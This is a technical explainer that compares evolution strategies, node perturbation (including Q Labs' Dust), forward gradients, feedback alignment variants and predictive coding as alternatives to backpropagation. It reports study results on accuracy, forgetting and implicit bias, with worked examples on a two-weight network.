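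Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared ES with GRPO in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, using a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and four tasks: Countdown, math, chemistry and reading comprehension. When they trained a separate model for each task, ES with 300 updates beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. They also used each method to train one model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task for ES. The ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

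Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. In a direction that doesn't affect the reward, the scores say nothing about the noise, so each weight moves by an average of N unrelated random numbers. With learning rate α, that is a random step of typical size α/√N. Over T updates and d weights, these steps add up to a distance of about

α√(Td/N).

For the first task, α was 0.00075, T was 100, d was about 4 billion and N was 30, which gives a distance of about 87 from noise alone. The measured distance was 87.3, so almost all the movement was noise. The distance for GRPO was 1.0.

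The two methods' weight changes were also nearly perpendicular. Yet when Hoy and colleagues blended the two models in different proportions, accuracy never dropped sharply. This fits the random walk, since movement that doesn't affect the reward can't create a drop in reward between two solutions. Similarly, when Ba and colleagues undid the smaller weight changes that ES had made and kept the larger ones, accuracy on the trained task barely changed until they had undone most of them.

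Here is how the three studies compare on forgetting:

| Study | Model size | Training | ES drift relative to GRPO | Other skills under ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 200 problems, 500 updates | About 1,000 times | HellaSwag down about 10% |
| Hoy and colleagues | 4 billion | Four tasks in turn, 200 problems and 100 updates each | 87 to 107 times | MMLU down 3.7 points, instruction following up 2.2 |
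| Ba and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | One or two passes through a math dataset | 41 to 44 times | Mostly preserved |

The first two largely agree. A direction that is flat for Countdown may not be flat for general knowledge, so moving far enough along it can damage other skills. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, ES and GRPO both scored 77.0% on MMLU after the first 100 updates, and their scores diverged only with further training. With 300 updates per task, ES clearly lost accuracy on earlier tasks. Abdi and colleagues kept training long after the new skill had stopped improving.

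Qiu and colleagues reported that ES keeps a model's outputs closer to the original than GRPO does, but they measured this on the task they were training the model on. Hoy and colleagues saw the same thing on their first task. They also found that ES tended to shift outputs more than GRPO did on tasks the model wasn't being trained on, though this varied a lot between runs.

Ba and colleagues disagree with Abdi and colleagues, attributing the forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. Their own ES models mostly kept their other skills. The suspicion is reasonable, but their evidence has two weaknesses.

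The evidence has two weaknesses. First, ES taught some of the models very little. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model went from 91.8% to 91.0% on GSM8K, the dataset it had trained on. Second, part of the evidence is the chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 tries. Two of the held-out tests are multiple choice, and on a question with four options, 32 random guesses will almost always include the right one. An experiment that varied only the size of the training set would help settle the dispute.

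### More chances of a right answer

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, is more informative when correct answers are hard to guess. It matters for open-ended problems, where people can generate many attempts and check them. Reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, because the model concentrates on a few kinds of answer and stops producing rarer ones that were also right.

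*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with reinforcement learning on math problems, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning was usually better with one try per problem, the methods were about equal with two, and ES was better with more. With enough tries, the original Qwen2.5 models did better than the versions trained by reinforcement learning, but not those trained by ES.

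Hayes and colleagues tested whether ES preserves variety only because it learns less. They counted the problems gained and lost on three math benchmarks with a 7-billion-weight model. The ES model gained 84 problems that the original had got wrong and lost 24 that it had got right. The reinforcement learning model gained 52 and lost 106. However, for this model size and the larger ones, they compared ES with models that other groups had trained and released, so differences in the training recipe could account for some of the gap.

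Ba and colleagues independently found the same pattern with smaller differences. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model and averaged its scores over four math benchmarks. GRPO raised pass@1 from 47.7% to 52.9%, and ES raised it to 49.9%. With 32 tries, ES scored 78.9% and GRPO scored 78.0%.

Hayes and colleagues think ES keeps more variety because it favours weights that tolerate noise. The reason may be simpler. The ES code from Qiu and colleagues, which Hayes and colleagues also used, scores each noisy copy of the model on the answer it gets by always choosing the most probable next word. Once the right word is the most probable, raising its probability further doesn't improve the score. GRPO directly raises the probability of answers that scored well, even if they were already likely.

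ES and GRPO can reach similar scores with very different weights and side effects. This difference in implicit bias arises even though ES estimates a gradient. The gradient is zero along a flat direction, so gradient descent doesn't move that way, but ES does because its gradient estimate is noisy.

But every model in these comparisons started from weights trained by gradient descent, and the solutions that Hoy and colleagues compared were still in the same connected region. Gan and Isola found that RandOpt scored close to zero on models without pretraining, so pretraining seems to create the abundance of good solutions nearby. Fine-tuning with ES keeps most of what the model has already learned, so it reveals little about the kind of network ES would produce from random weights.

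## Perturbing activations to train without a backward pass

Node perturbation adds noise to a network's activations instead of its weights. The idea dates from around 1990, and for most of its history it worked only on small networks. In October 2026 Q Labs used it to pretrain transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and under some conditions the results were close to those of backpropagation.

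### From a nudge to a weight update

In the two-weight network, the hidden activation h is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5. If we keep both weights fixed and raise h to 0.6, the output becomes 1.2 and the loss falls to 0.32. If we lower h to 0.4, the output becomes 0.8 and the loss rises to 0.72. The loss therefore changes by −0.4 as h goes from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives a slope of −2, the same value that backpropagation calculated by working back from the output.

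Multiplying this slope by the unit's input, x = 1, gives the slope for w1, which is also −2. The same test on the output, moving it from 1 to 1.1 or 0.9, gives losses of 0.405 and 0.605, so the slope is −1. Multiplying that by the output unit's input, h = 0.5, gives a slope of −0.5 for w2.

We can do the last multiplication without an experiment, because we already know how a unit's weighted sum depends on each weight. If an input is 3, raising its weight by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.03. A unit with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 weights, and one measured slope is enough to update them all.

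Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2023), in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, give the usual procedure for a whole network:

1. Run the network normally and record the loss.
2. Run it again with random noise ε, of standard deviation σ, added to every unit's weighted sum.
3. Multiply the change in loss, δL, by ε/σ² to estimate the error at each sum.
4. Multiply each layer's estimated errors by that layer's inputs x to get the weight slopes, δL · (ε/σ²) · xᵀ, and take a small step against them.

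When the noise is very small and only one layer receives it, averaging over many noise samples provably recovers that layer's exact gradient.

### Why there is less to estimate

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, weight noise needs almost 17 million random directions before the error in the gradient estimate shrinks to the length of the gradient. Output noise needs about 4,096 for a single input. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a single trained layer, where weight noise needs a much smaller learning rate or more averaging as the number of inputs grows, but output noise does not.

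In deep networks the advantage is smaller, because noise in every other layer also affects the loss. Dalm and colleagues cite Hiratani and colleagues (2022), who found that node perturbation needed 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation and that the weights often diverged. Dalm and colleagues improved the results by removing correlations between each layer's inputs and by perturbing one layer at a time, which requires an extra forward pass per layer. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, a six-layer network still learned almost nothing with one noise sample per update, but with 100 samples its progress closely followed backpropagation's.

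### Forward gradients

Perturbing activations with nonzero noise gives only an approximate slope. Forward-mode differentiation calculates the exact slope along a chosen direction by computing each activation's rate of change alongside the activation during the forward pass.

In the direction (1, −1), w1 rises as fast as w2 falls. The hidden activation changes at a rate of 1, and the output, w2·h, changes at a rate of 2 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1) = 1.5. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is −1, so the loss changes at a rate of −1.5. Evolution strategies (ES) gave −1.515 along the same direction. Multiplying −1.5 by the direction gives an estimate called a forward gradient, which is −1.5 for w1 and +1.5 for w2. Forward gradients are correct on average over random directions, but a single one can be as inaccurate as a single ES estimate. Here, it has the wrong sign for w2. The method also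 needs usable slopes throughout the network, so it isn't a zeroth-order method.

Forward gradients can also use random directions in activation space. Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guess a Gradient*, compared guesses made in weight space and activation space on an image classifier with six layers of width 1,024. They measured each guess's cosine similarity to the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average was 0.0003 for guesses in weight space and 0.016 for guesses in activation space.

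That is about fifty times better, but the guess is still almost perpendicular to the true gradient. As with ES, though, very poor guesses can be enough to train a network. When Singhal and colleagues constructed unbiased guesses with a similarity of 0.03, the classifier reached high training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

### Dust

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate loss at each one. Dust, the method from Dahal and colleagues at Q Labs, adds independent noise at every token. Each token then acts as one member of a population, so a single forward pass tests thousands of members. This matters because pretraining with weight noise needs large populations, as Sarkar and colleagues found with EGGROLL.

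机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Dust assigns credit. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, so noise at one token can change the predictions at later ones. Dust rewards the noise at a token for any improvement in that token's loss, plus a discounted share of the improvement at later tokens. It estimates the error at the layer's output by averaging the noise, weighted by these rewards. It multiplies this estimate by the layer's input, as in ordinary node perturbation.

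Some parts of the transformer have their own rules:

- Inside attention, Dust doesn't use the token losses directly. It rewards noise according to how the noise changes attention's output, given the error it has already estimated there.
- At the output head, which produces the scores for the next token, Dust adds noise to stored scores and recalculates only the loss. Extra samples are therefore cheap.

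Different types of layer receive noise in separate runs, which reuse stored results from the clean run, so that their effects don't mix.

These rules make Dust less of a blind search than the word "perturbation" suggests. Like the chain rule, Dust uses the error at attention's output to work out the errors inside it, but with a measurement in place of a derivative. The discount also introduces some bias, because if Dust gives later tokens less than full credit, its average update can't exactly equal the gradient, however many samples it takes.

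Dahal and colleagues tested models with 2 million to 243 million weights. According to 机器之心, Dust with 64 noise samples beat EGGROLL with a population of 16,384. Dahal and colleagues estimate an overall efficiency gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times with 1 million or more training tokens, but the estimate relies on extrapolation.

The 243-million-weight model also outperformed one 120 times smaller at most population sizes. The extra noise in the larger model didn't cancel the benefit of its size, contrary to what sceptics of zeroth-order methods would have expected. This doesn't prove that larger models' gradients are easier to estimate, since larger models usually do better under backpropagation too.

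Dust's estimates aligned more closely with backpropagation's gradient as the population grew. Dahal and colleagues found good alignment at every scale they checked, up to 1 billion tokens. This is encouraging for longer training runs, but the longest one used only 20 million tokens, so longer runs are still needed to test the method at that scale.

With plain SGD and a large population, Dust matched backpropagation and in several settings beat it. 机器之心 notes that some of those wins come from fitted curves rather than completed runs. It also describes a reproduction by SOTAAZ Lab, which largely confirmed the SGD results for a single pass through the data but found only a small difference between the methods. Backpropagation did clearly better, with far less compute, when it used a better optimizer or made several passes.

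With AdamW, Dust trails backpropagation, probably in part because Adam divides by the typical size of the slope estimates, which noise inflates. If the true slope is 0.01 but the estimates scatter around it by about 0.1, Adam divides by roughly 0.1, and the weight moves about a tenth as fast as it would with exact slopes.

Sadhika Malladi, who led the work on MeZO, objected to the high losses in the comparison and to the choice of horizontal axis. Both are good reasons for caution. Dust's best loss in Q Labs' own benchmark was 4.167, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 65 equally likely tokens. A model at that stage is still learning fairly crude patterns, and a rough gradient might be enough for those but not for later ones. Dust also needs many forward passes for each token of training text, and plotting loss against tokens would hide that extra computation.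 Plotting loss against computation instead would put backpropagation far ahead.

### The Noise speedrun

Q Labs turned its benchmark, Noise, into an open contest. Every entry must train the same 37.7-million-weight model on the same 10 million tokens of web text, using each token only once. The rules forbid a hand-written backward pass and all automatic differentiation, including forward mode. The contest has two tracks, one for the lowest final loss and one for the shortest time to reach a loss of 4.2.

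| | Dust with AdamW, at launch | Record after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 4.167 | 3.676 |
| Time to a loss of 4.2 | 1.76 hours | 1.6 seconds |

The new record beat backpropagation with Adam, which reached 3.769. But backpropagation was still ahead when it used the same optimizer as the record, which suggests that the record beat Adam because of its optimizer and not because of better credit assignment.

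The biggest jump in both tracks came from an entry that replaced random noise with a Hadamard cycle, a complete set of perpendicular patterns of +1 and −1. The smallest such set is (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two directions that nearly recovered the gradient of the two-weight network under ES. With a complete set, the method can separate each neuron's effect from the others' without having to average out random errors. Another entry measures the error once, at the top of the network, and passes it down to every block of layers. This resembles a backward pass, except that backpropagation would adjust the error as it passed through each block.

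Entrants therefore made progress largely by measuring the gradient more systematically, or by approximating how backpropagation distributes it. Faster GPU code and splitting the work across several GPUs also helped, so the roughly 4,000-fold speedup isn't all due to better learning. Q Labs says that most of the records refine earlier ones for this setting and that scaling up will take more fundamental changes. It announced that both tracks would move to 30 million training tokens.

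### Backpropagation with less memory

Activation checkpointing also lets backpropagation use much less memory, by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the others during the backward pass.

Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, compared checkpointing with forward gradients and zeroth-order methods for fine-tuning. These are their results for the basic version of each method on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The memory and computation figures are for sorting news articles by topic:

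| Method | News topics | GSM8K math | Peak memory | Computation until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 94.2% | 54.3% | 11.66 GB | 1× |
| Forward gradients | 80.5% | 37.7% | 12.21 GB | 3.2× |
| Zeroth-order, one direction per step | 73.6% | 36.3% | 5.99 GB | 3.8× |

Forward gradients saved no memory compared with checkpointing. The zeroth-order method halved memory use, which could matter to someone with a small GPU, but greatly reduced accuracy. Using ten directions per step raised its accuracy on news topics to 86.7% and its total computation to about 37 times that of backpropagation.

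Panchal and colleagues also found that forward gradients were stable under SGD but not under AdamW, where the measured slopes spiked to 8–10 times their usual size. Large slopes caused large updates, which made the weights larger, which made later slopes larger still. Something similar could be adding to Dust's trouble with AdamW.

All these methods perturbed weights, usually those of small added matrices, so the comparison doesn't test Dust directly, but it does weaken the argument for giving up the backward pass just to save memory. The case for node perturbation is stronger where backpropagation can't run, as in networks with discontinuities or on noisy analog hardware. Dalm and colleagues trained one version using two noisy runs and no clean one, and it performed almost as well as it had with a clean run.

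### How much of gradient descent's bias remains

A method that succeeds by recovering the gradient should largely inherit gradient descent's implicit bias. Node perturbation should inherit more of it than ES does, for two reasons.

In the two-weight network, ES slowly drifts towards the flattest solution, where both weights are about 1.41, but node perturbation doesn't, as long as step 4 uses the clean inputs. The loss is quadratic in each activation, so the average slope is exact for noise of any size. With tiny steps, training ends at 0.93 and 2.15, as it does under gradient descent.

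The other reason is that node perturbation multiplies its noisy errors by the layer's real inputs. If an input is always zero, its weight stays fixed, whereas under ES that weight changes at random. This can determine which solution training finds. A linear model with more weights than training examples can have many solutions that fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, because it only moves the weights along the training inputs. Node perturbation has the same restriction, so if it fits the data perfectly, it must find the same solution. ES doesn't, which is part of why its weights drifted so far in fine-tuning.

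The match is less exact in real networks, because Gaussian noise on the activations smooths the loss too, as *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) explains. If that noise is large enough to matter, it could favour networks that tolerate disturbed activations, which isn't the same as tolerating disturbed weights.

Systematic errors in the estimate are more worrying than smoothing. Singhal and colleagues used the network's own weights to shape their guesses, which made each guess better but biased the average. One version reached over 95% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 33% on new images. They suspect that the guesses and the weights restricted each other to fewer and fewer directions. Another biased version, on a different architecture, scored 77.4% on new images, against 77.6% for backpropagation, so a biased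 estimate doesn't always lead to a bad solution. But the first result shows that a rule can be fairly well aligned with the gradient, fit the training data, and still generalize very differently. Dust's discounted credit and the shortcuts in Noise are also biased, and low training loss alone wouldn't reveal whether they generalize poorly.

Dahal and colleagues hope that search will eventually generalize better than backpropagation, because it might explore solutions that gradient methods miss. Their alignment results weaken this hope for Dust in its present form, because the more closely its updates match the gradient, the less reason we have to expect it to find solutions that gradient descent wouldn't.

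## Feedback alignment: sending errors back through random connections

Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights instead of the network's forward weights. Its updates only roughly follow the gradient, but it still trains small networks nearly as well as backpropagation, because the forward weights adapt to the random ones.

### The weight transport problem

In the two-weight network, backpropagation used w2 twice, once to compute the output and once to pass the error back. A computer can read the number from memory both times. In a brain, each connection carries signals in only one direction, so the error would have to return through a separate connection of exactly the same strength. According to the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), researchers recognized this "weight transport problem" in the 1980s and long took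 it as evidence that brains can't use backpropagation. Brain-like analog chips have the same problem.

A layer's weights form a matrix W, and the backward pass multiplies the error by the transpose Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues replaced Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix B. If e is the error at the output, the layer below receives Be instead of Wᵀe. The rest of the update stays the same.

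In a deeper network, feedback alignment passes the error back through one random matrix after another. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, instead sent the output error directly to each hidden layer through that layer's own random matrix. With direct feedback alignment (DFA), hidden layers don't need an error signal from the layer above, so all layers can update at once. The two methods are identical in a network with a single hidden layer.

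### Two random choices in the two-weight network

Let w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2 again, with an input of 1 and a target of 2, but now a fixed number B replaces w2 on the backward route. Let e = 2 − y be the output's shortfall. At each step, w1 changes by ηeB and w2 changes by ηe·w1. The update for w2 is the same as in backpropagation because it doesn't use the backward route.

If S is the running total of ηe over all the steps so far, and the steps are very small, then

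w1 = 0.5 + B·S

w2 = 2 + 0.5·S + B·S²/2.

Training stops when w1·w2 = 2. With B = +1, that happens at S ≈ 0.38. With B = −1, w1 first falls below zero, which lowers the output to about −1.7 when it needs to rise, and the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 6.8. Once w1 is negative, w2 starts to fall as well and eventually becomes negative too. Their product is then positive, and training ends at S ≈ 2.93.

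| Backward route | Final w1 | Final w2 | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2 (backpropagation) | 0.93 | 2.15 | Falls throughout |
| B = +1 | 0.88 | 2.26 | Falls throughout |
| B = −1 | −2.43 | −0.82 | Rises to 6.8, then falls to 0 |

All three networks compute y = 2x. Backpropagation leaves w2² − w1² unchanged, but feedback alignment leaves w2 − w1²/(2B) unchanged, so the solution it finds depends on B. In a real network, the random feedback matrix therefore adds variation between runs, and it could also affect which features the network learns.

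Learning works because of the term B·S²/2. The feedback pushes w1 in the direction of B, so the hidden activation carries the sign of B, and w2 takes on that sign because it learns from the hidden activation. In a larger network, Wᵀ similarly tends to turn towards B, which gives feedback alignment its name. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020), in *Align, then memorise*, credit Lillicrap and colleagues with the first theoretical account of this, for two-layer linear networks.

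The alignment is only partial. With B fixed at +1, w2 ends at 2.26, so even at the end w1 gets less than half the update that backpropagation would give it. An earlier preprint of the work, *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014), reports that the updates don't converge to backpropagation's, although under certain conditions the error provably falls to zero.

The recovery from B = −1 also requires a hidden activation that can become negative. With a ReLU hidden unit, which outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, w1 would fall to zero and stay there, leaving the loss at 2. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, saw a similar failure in a chain of two spiking neurons. In about half of their runs, the random feedback started with the wrong sign, and the lower weight moved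 away from its target.

Wide layers should be less fragile because about half of the random feedback weights will have the right sign, so the early updates to lower layers are closer to useless than to harmful.

### Where random feedback stopped working

Random feedback lowers accuracy only slightly on a small fully connected network. In *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer network of this kind on CIFAR-10. It reached 54.1% accuracy with backpropagation, 52.2% with feedback alignment and 51.3% with DFA.

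Feedback alignment has much more trouble with convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition. Refinetti and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bartunov and colleagues as evidence that it fails on them. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so its full weight matrix has a repeating pattern. A random matrix has no such pattern, and the forward weights are too constrained to align with it. The method can still work on small convolutional networks. Nøkland reported zero training error with DFA on some, and in Caillon and colleagues' tests a shallow one lost only about five points on CIFAR-10. But on VGG-16, a deeper network, DFA scored 1% on a dataset with 100 categories, no better than guessing.

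DFA looked more promising on transformers until Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, measured how its results changed with scale. They trained language models with 57 million to 509 million weights on 30 billion tokens and compared the lowest loss that DFA and backpropagation could reach for each amount of computation.

The comparison was set up in DFA's favour. Random feedback carried the error only to each block of layers, ordinary backpropagation carried it through the layers inside the block, and the researchers didn't count the computation this backpropagation used. They credited DFA with needing about a third less computation overall. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 15% with backpropagation and 9% with DFA. Training only the top layer gave about 4%, so the lower layers were learning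 something with DFA, but DFA fell further behind backpropagation as the models grew. Backpropagation would have stayed ahead even if DFA's backward pass and weight updates had needed no computation.

Filipovich and colleagues found no scale at which DFA was more efficient than backpropagation. They acknowledged that new techniques might change this, but they had already tried several. Julien Launay, one of the four researchers, had led a much more optimistic paper on DFA in 2020.

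### GrAPE: learning the feedback, with some help

GrAPE, a method by Caillon and colleagues, adjusts the feedback matrices during training instead of leaving them random. For each layer, it uses forward-mode differentiation to calculate how a random nudge would change the network's output. This gives a crude estimate of what the feedback matrix should be, and GrAPE turns the matrix slightly towards that estimate. All layers then update at once, as in DFA.

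GrAPE also uses backpropagation occasionally. In the main version, one batch per epoch (a full pass through the training data) gets an ordinary backpropagation update, which the researchers call calibration. For one of the networks, that was one batch in about 195. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, for four image networks:

| Network | DFA | DFA with calibration | GrAPE | GrAPE with calibration | Backpropagation |
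|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16 | 1.0% | 29.4% | 32.4% | 56.9% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 20.9% | 59.8% | 24.3% | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-56 | 24.3% | 62.4% | 29.3% | 66.9% | 71.4% |

Counting two further tests on Tiny ImageNet, GrAPE with calibration closed 81% to 93% of the gap between DFA and backpropagation, compared with only 7% to 45% without calibration. On the two ResNets, most of the improvement came from calibration rather than the learned feedback, since plain DFA with calibration closed about 80% to 85% of the gap. When the researchers calibrated only once every 50 epochs, GrAPE's accuracy on ResNet-20 dropped to 36.8%.

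Changing about one update in 200 nearly tripled DFA's accuracy on ResNet-20, which is odd. Caillon and colleagues suggest that forward-mode estimates get noisier in larger models, so training needs an occasional exact step. That may be true of GrAPE, but plain DFA doesn't use those estimates, and calibration helped it about as much as it helped GrAPE on both ResNets. Until someone explains this, it's hard to say how much of the final network is due to random feedback.

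The method also helped on a transformer. Perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, was 52.0 with DFA, 33.1 with calibrated GrAPE and 29.8 with backpropagation. Here too, backpropagation ran inside each block. The main implementation updated the layers one after another and was 6% to 20% slower per step than backpropagation or DFA. A small prototype that ran them in parallel took about a third of backpropagation's time per batch.

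### Feedback that aligns itself

Another way to avoid weight transport is to let the backward weights learn to match the forward ones. In 1994, Kolen and Pollack proposed giving each backward weight the same updates as its forward partner and shrinking both by a small fraction at every step. The shared updates don't change the difference between the two weights, so the shrinking makes it decay to zero. Gierlich and colleagues object that this replaces the problem of copying weights with one of copying updates. In their simulations of small spiking networks, slight differences in how two connections responded to the same activity were enough to make their strengths diverge.

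Their own method, spike-based alignment learning (SAL), relies on noise. Suppose two neurons connect to each other, and both fire somewhat at random. If the connection from the first to the second is stronger, the second neuron tends to fire soon after the first, while the first responds more slowly to the second. Both connections are exposed to the same spikes, so each has the information needed to correct the imbalance. SAL weakens a connection when the receiving neuron fires after the sending one and strengthens it when the order is reversed, making larger changes when the spikes are closer together. These changes cancel on average once the two connections are equally strong. If only the backward connection follows this rule, its strength converges to that of the forward one.

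In the chain of two neurons, SAL fixed the wrong-sign problem. The lower weight moved away from its target for about five epochs, until the feedback changed sign, then reversed and reached it. The feedback changed to match the sign of the forward weight, unlike in the B = −1 example, where w2 had to change sign instead.

Gierlich and colleagues also tested SAL on three image datasets. Backpropagation was the most accurate on each, fixed random feedback was the least accurate, and SAL was in between, slightly ahead of two other alignment methods. But the image classifier wasn't a spiking network. Ordinary training alternated with sessions in a separate spiking simulation, which aligned the feedback for only the last three of five layers. Mihai Petrovici, who leads the group, says in the University of Bern's announcement that the goal "is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers".

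SAL still assumes that each forward connection has a backward partner. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, which PNAS published in October 2026. Liao's reason is that "the brain has to organize itself", as he told Michalowski (2026) in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*.

Their circuit, the Self-Assembling Motif (SAM), has a forward stream of neurons and a feedback stream, which can differ in size. Random connections link the two streams in both directions and carry only learning signals. Every connection, within or between streams, changes in proportion to the product of a signal at each end, and also decays slightly. The two sets of connections between the streams come to match for the same reason as in Kolen and Pollack's method.

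The proof of this requires both sets of bridges to learn at the same rate. Liao and colleagues report that their networks worked best with unequal rates, so the proof may not cover their main results. With unequal rates, the bridges would probably still match in pattern, though not in strength. They also don't prove that the feedback stream as a whole comes to match the forward one. They observed this in stable runs, and they show that if the two streams match, SAM's update is approximately the SGD update multiplied by a matrix that the network learns.

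On CIFAR-10, SAM reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for backpropagation with SGD and 47.9% for feedback alignment. It beat SGD on six of seven image datasets, but by less than two percentage points each time. These networks are small and fully connected, whereas Caillon and colleagues' shallow convolutional network reached 74.7% on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation. The learned matrix acts much like a more elaborate optimizer, so Adam would have been a more informative baseline than SGD.

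Depth may be the larger obstacle. One run with four hidden layers diverged with settings that had worked for three, although Liao and colleagues say that tuning the learning rates can often prevent this. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the paper, Huh (2026) explains that small mismatches compound as the error travels back through the layers. The feedback stream also ignores which forward units are active for a given input, information that backpropagation relies on.

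Huh also raises a concern about implicit bias. SAM's learned matrix shrinks towards a few dominant directions during training, which might favour simple solutions but could also stop the network from learning features outside those directions. Liao and colleagues thought the trained weight matrices broadly resembled those from SGD, and left it to future work to compare in detail what the networks had learned.

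## Predictive coding: settling the activations before changing the weights

During training with predictive coding, a network's hidden activations first shift until they fit both the input and the target as well as they can. Each weight then changes so that the network will produce something closer to those activations next time.

*Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels, 2025) traces the idea from work on signal compression in the 1950s to Rao and Ballard's later theory of the visual cortex. In that theory, higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower ones, and only the errors travel upwards. Researchers usually compare backpropagation with Whittington and Bogacz's (2017) version, in which predictions run from input to output, as in an ordinary network.

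### Two phases

Each layer's activations predict those of the next layer. The difference between a layer's actual activations and the prediction is its error, and the energy is half the sum of all the squared errors:

E = ½ Σ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

Here hₖ is the list of activations in layer k, and fₖ is the ordinary computation of that layer, including its weights. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the network forward to get starting activations. Every prediction is then exactly right.
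2. Replace the output with the target, keep the input fixed, and move the hidden activations downhill on the energy until they settle.
3. Change each weight to reduce the energy further. In a linear layer, the change is proportional to the error at the weight's output end times the activation at its input end.

In the two-weight network, with an input of 1 and a target of 2, the energy is

E = ½(h − w1)² + ½(2 − w2·h)².

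With w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, the slope of the energy with respect to h is 5h − 4.5. The hidden activation moves from 0.5 to 0.9, where the slope is zero. The error at the hidden unit is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the error at the output is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The update for w1 is proportional to 0.4 · 1 = 0.4 and the update for w2 to 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.18, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 under backpropagation.

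The two settled errors are related as they are in backpropagation, since 0.4 is w2 times 0.2. But the output error is a fifth of its original size, because the change in the hidden activation has already corrected most of it. A larger learning rate could make up for the smaller error. The ratio between the two weight updates also differs, because the update for w2 uses the settled activation, 0.9, while backpropagation uses 0.5.

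The weight updates are local, but the settling phase still sends the output error back through w2, so standard predictive coding doesn't solve the weight transport problem by itself. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) points to relaxed variants that avoid it.

If we treat each activation as a random variable with a normal distribution around its prediction, the energy measures how improbable a set of activations is. The settled value, 0.9, is then the most probable hidden activation given the input and the target. The theory allows a network to give less weight to more uncertain predictions, but in practice most networks weight all errors equally.

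### Descending a different function

Innocenti's thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, derives an exact formula for the settled energy of any linear network. For the two-weight network it is

½(2 − w1·w2)² / (1 + w2²),

which is the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w2². At the start this is 0.5/5 = 0.1, and its slopes are −0.4 and −0.18, the updates we found above. So the updates are only a pseudo-gradient of the loss, but they are the exact gradient of a rescaled loss.

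The two functions reach zero at the same weights, so predictive coding has the same perfect solutions as backpropagation, but it can lead to a different one. Raising w2 reduces the energy in two ways, by improving the output and by increasing the divisor, so w2 gets a larger share of the change. With tiny steps, predictive coding ends at about 0.92 and 2.18, whereas gradient descent ends at 0.93 and 2.15. To two decimal places, the first pair is the closest solution to the starting weights. In the thesis's experiments on networks of this kind, predictive coding's early updates also pointed much more directly at the nearest solution than backpropagation's did.

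### When it matches backpropagation

Whittington and Bogacz showed that predictive coding approximates backpropagation if the output error has little weight compared with the errors inside the network. In the example, we can multiply the second term of the energy by a small number and let h settle again:

| Weight on the output error | Settled h | Ratio of the updates, w1 to w2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
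| 0.1 | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 4 |

With less pull from the target, h stays closer to its forward-pass value, and the updates point in nearly the same direction as the gradient. Millidge and colleagues (2022) extended the approximation to networks of almost any structure, including convolutional and recurrent ones. Another variant matches backpropagation exactly by changing each layer's weights at a precise moment during settling, which seems implausible in a brain.

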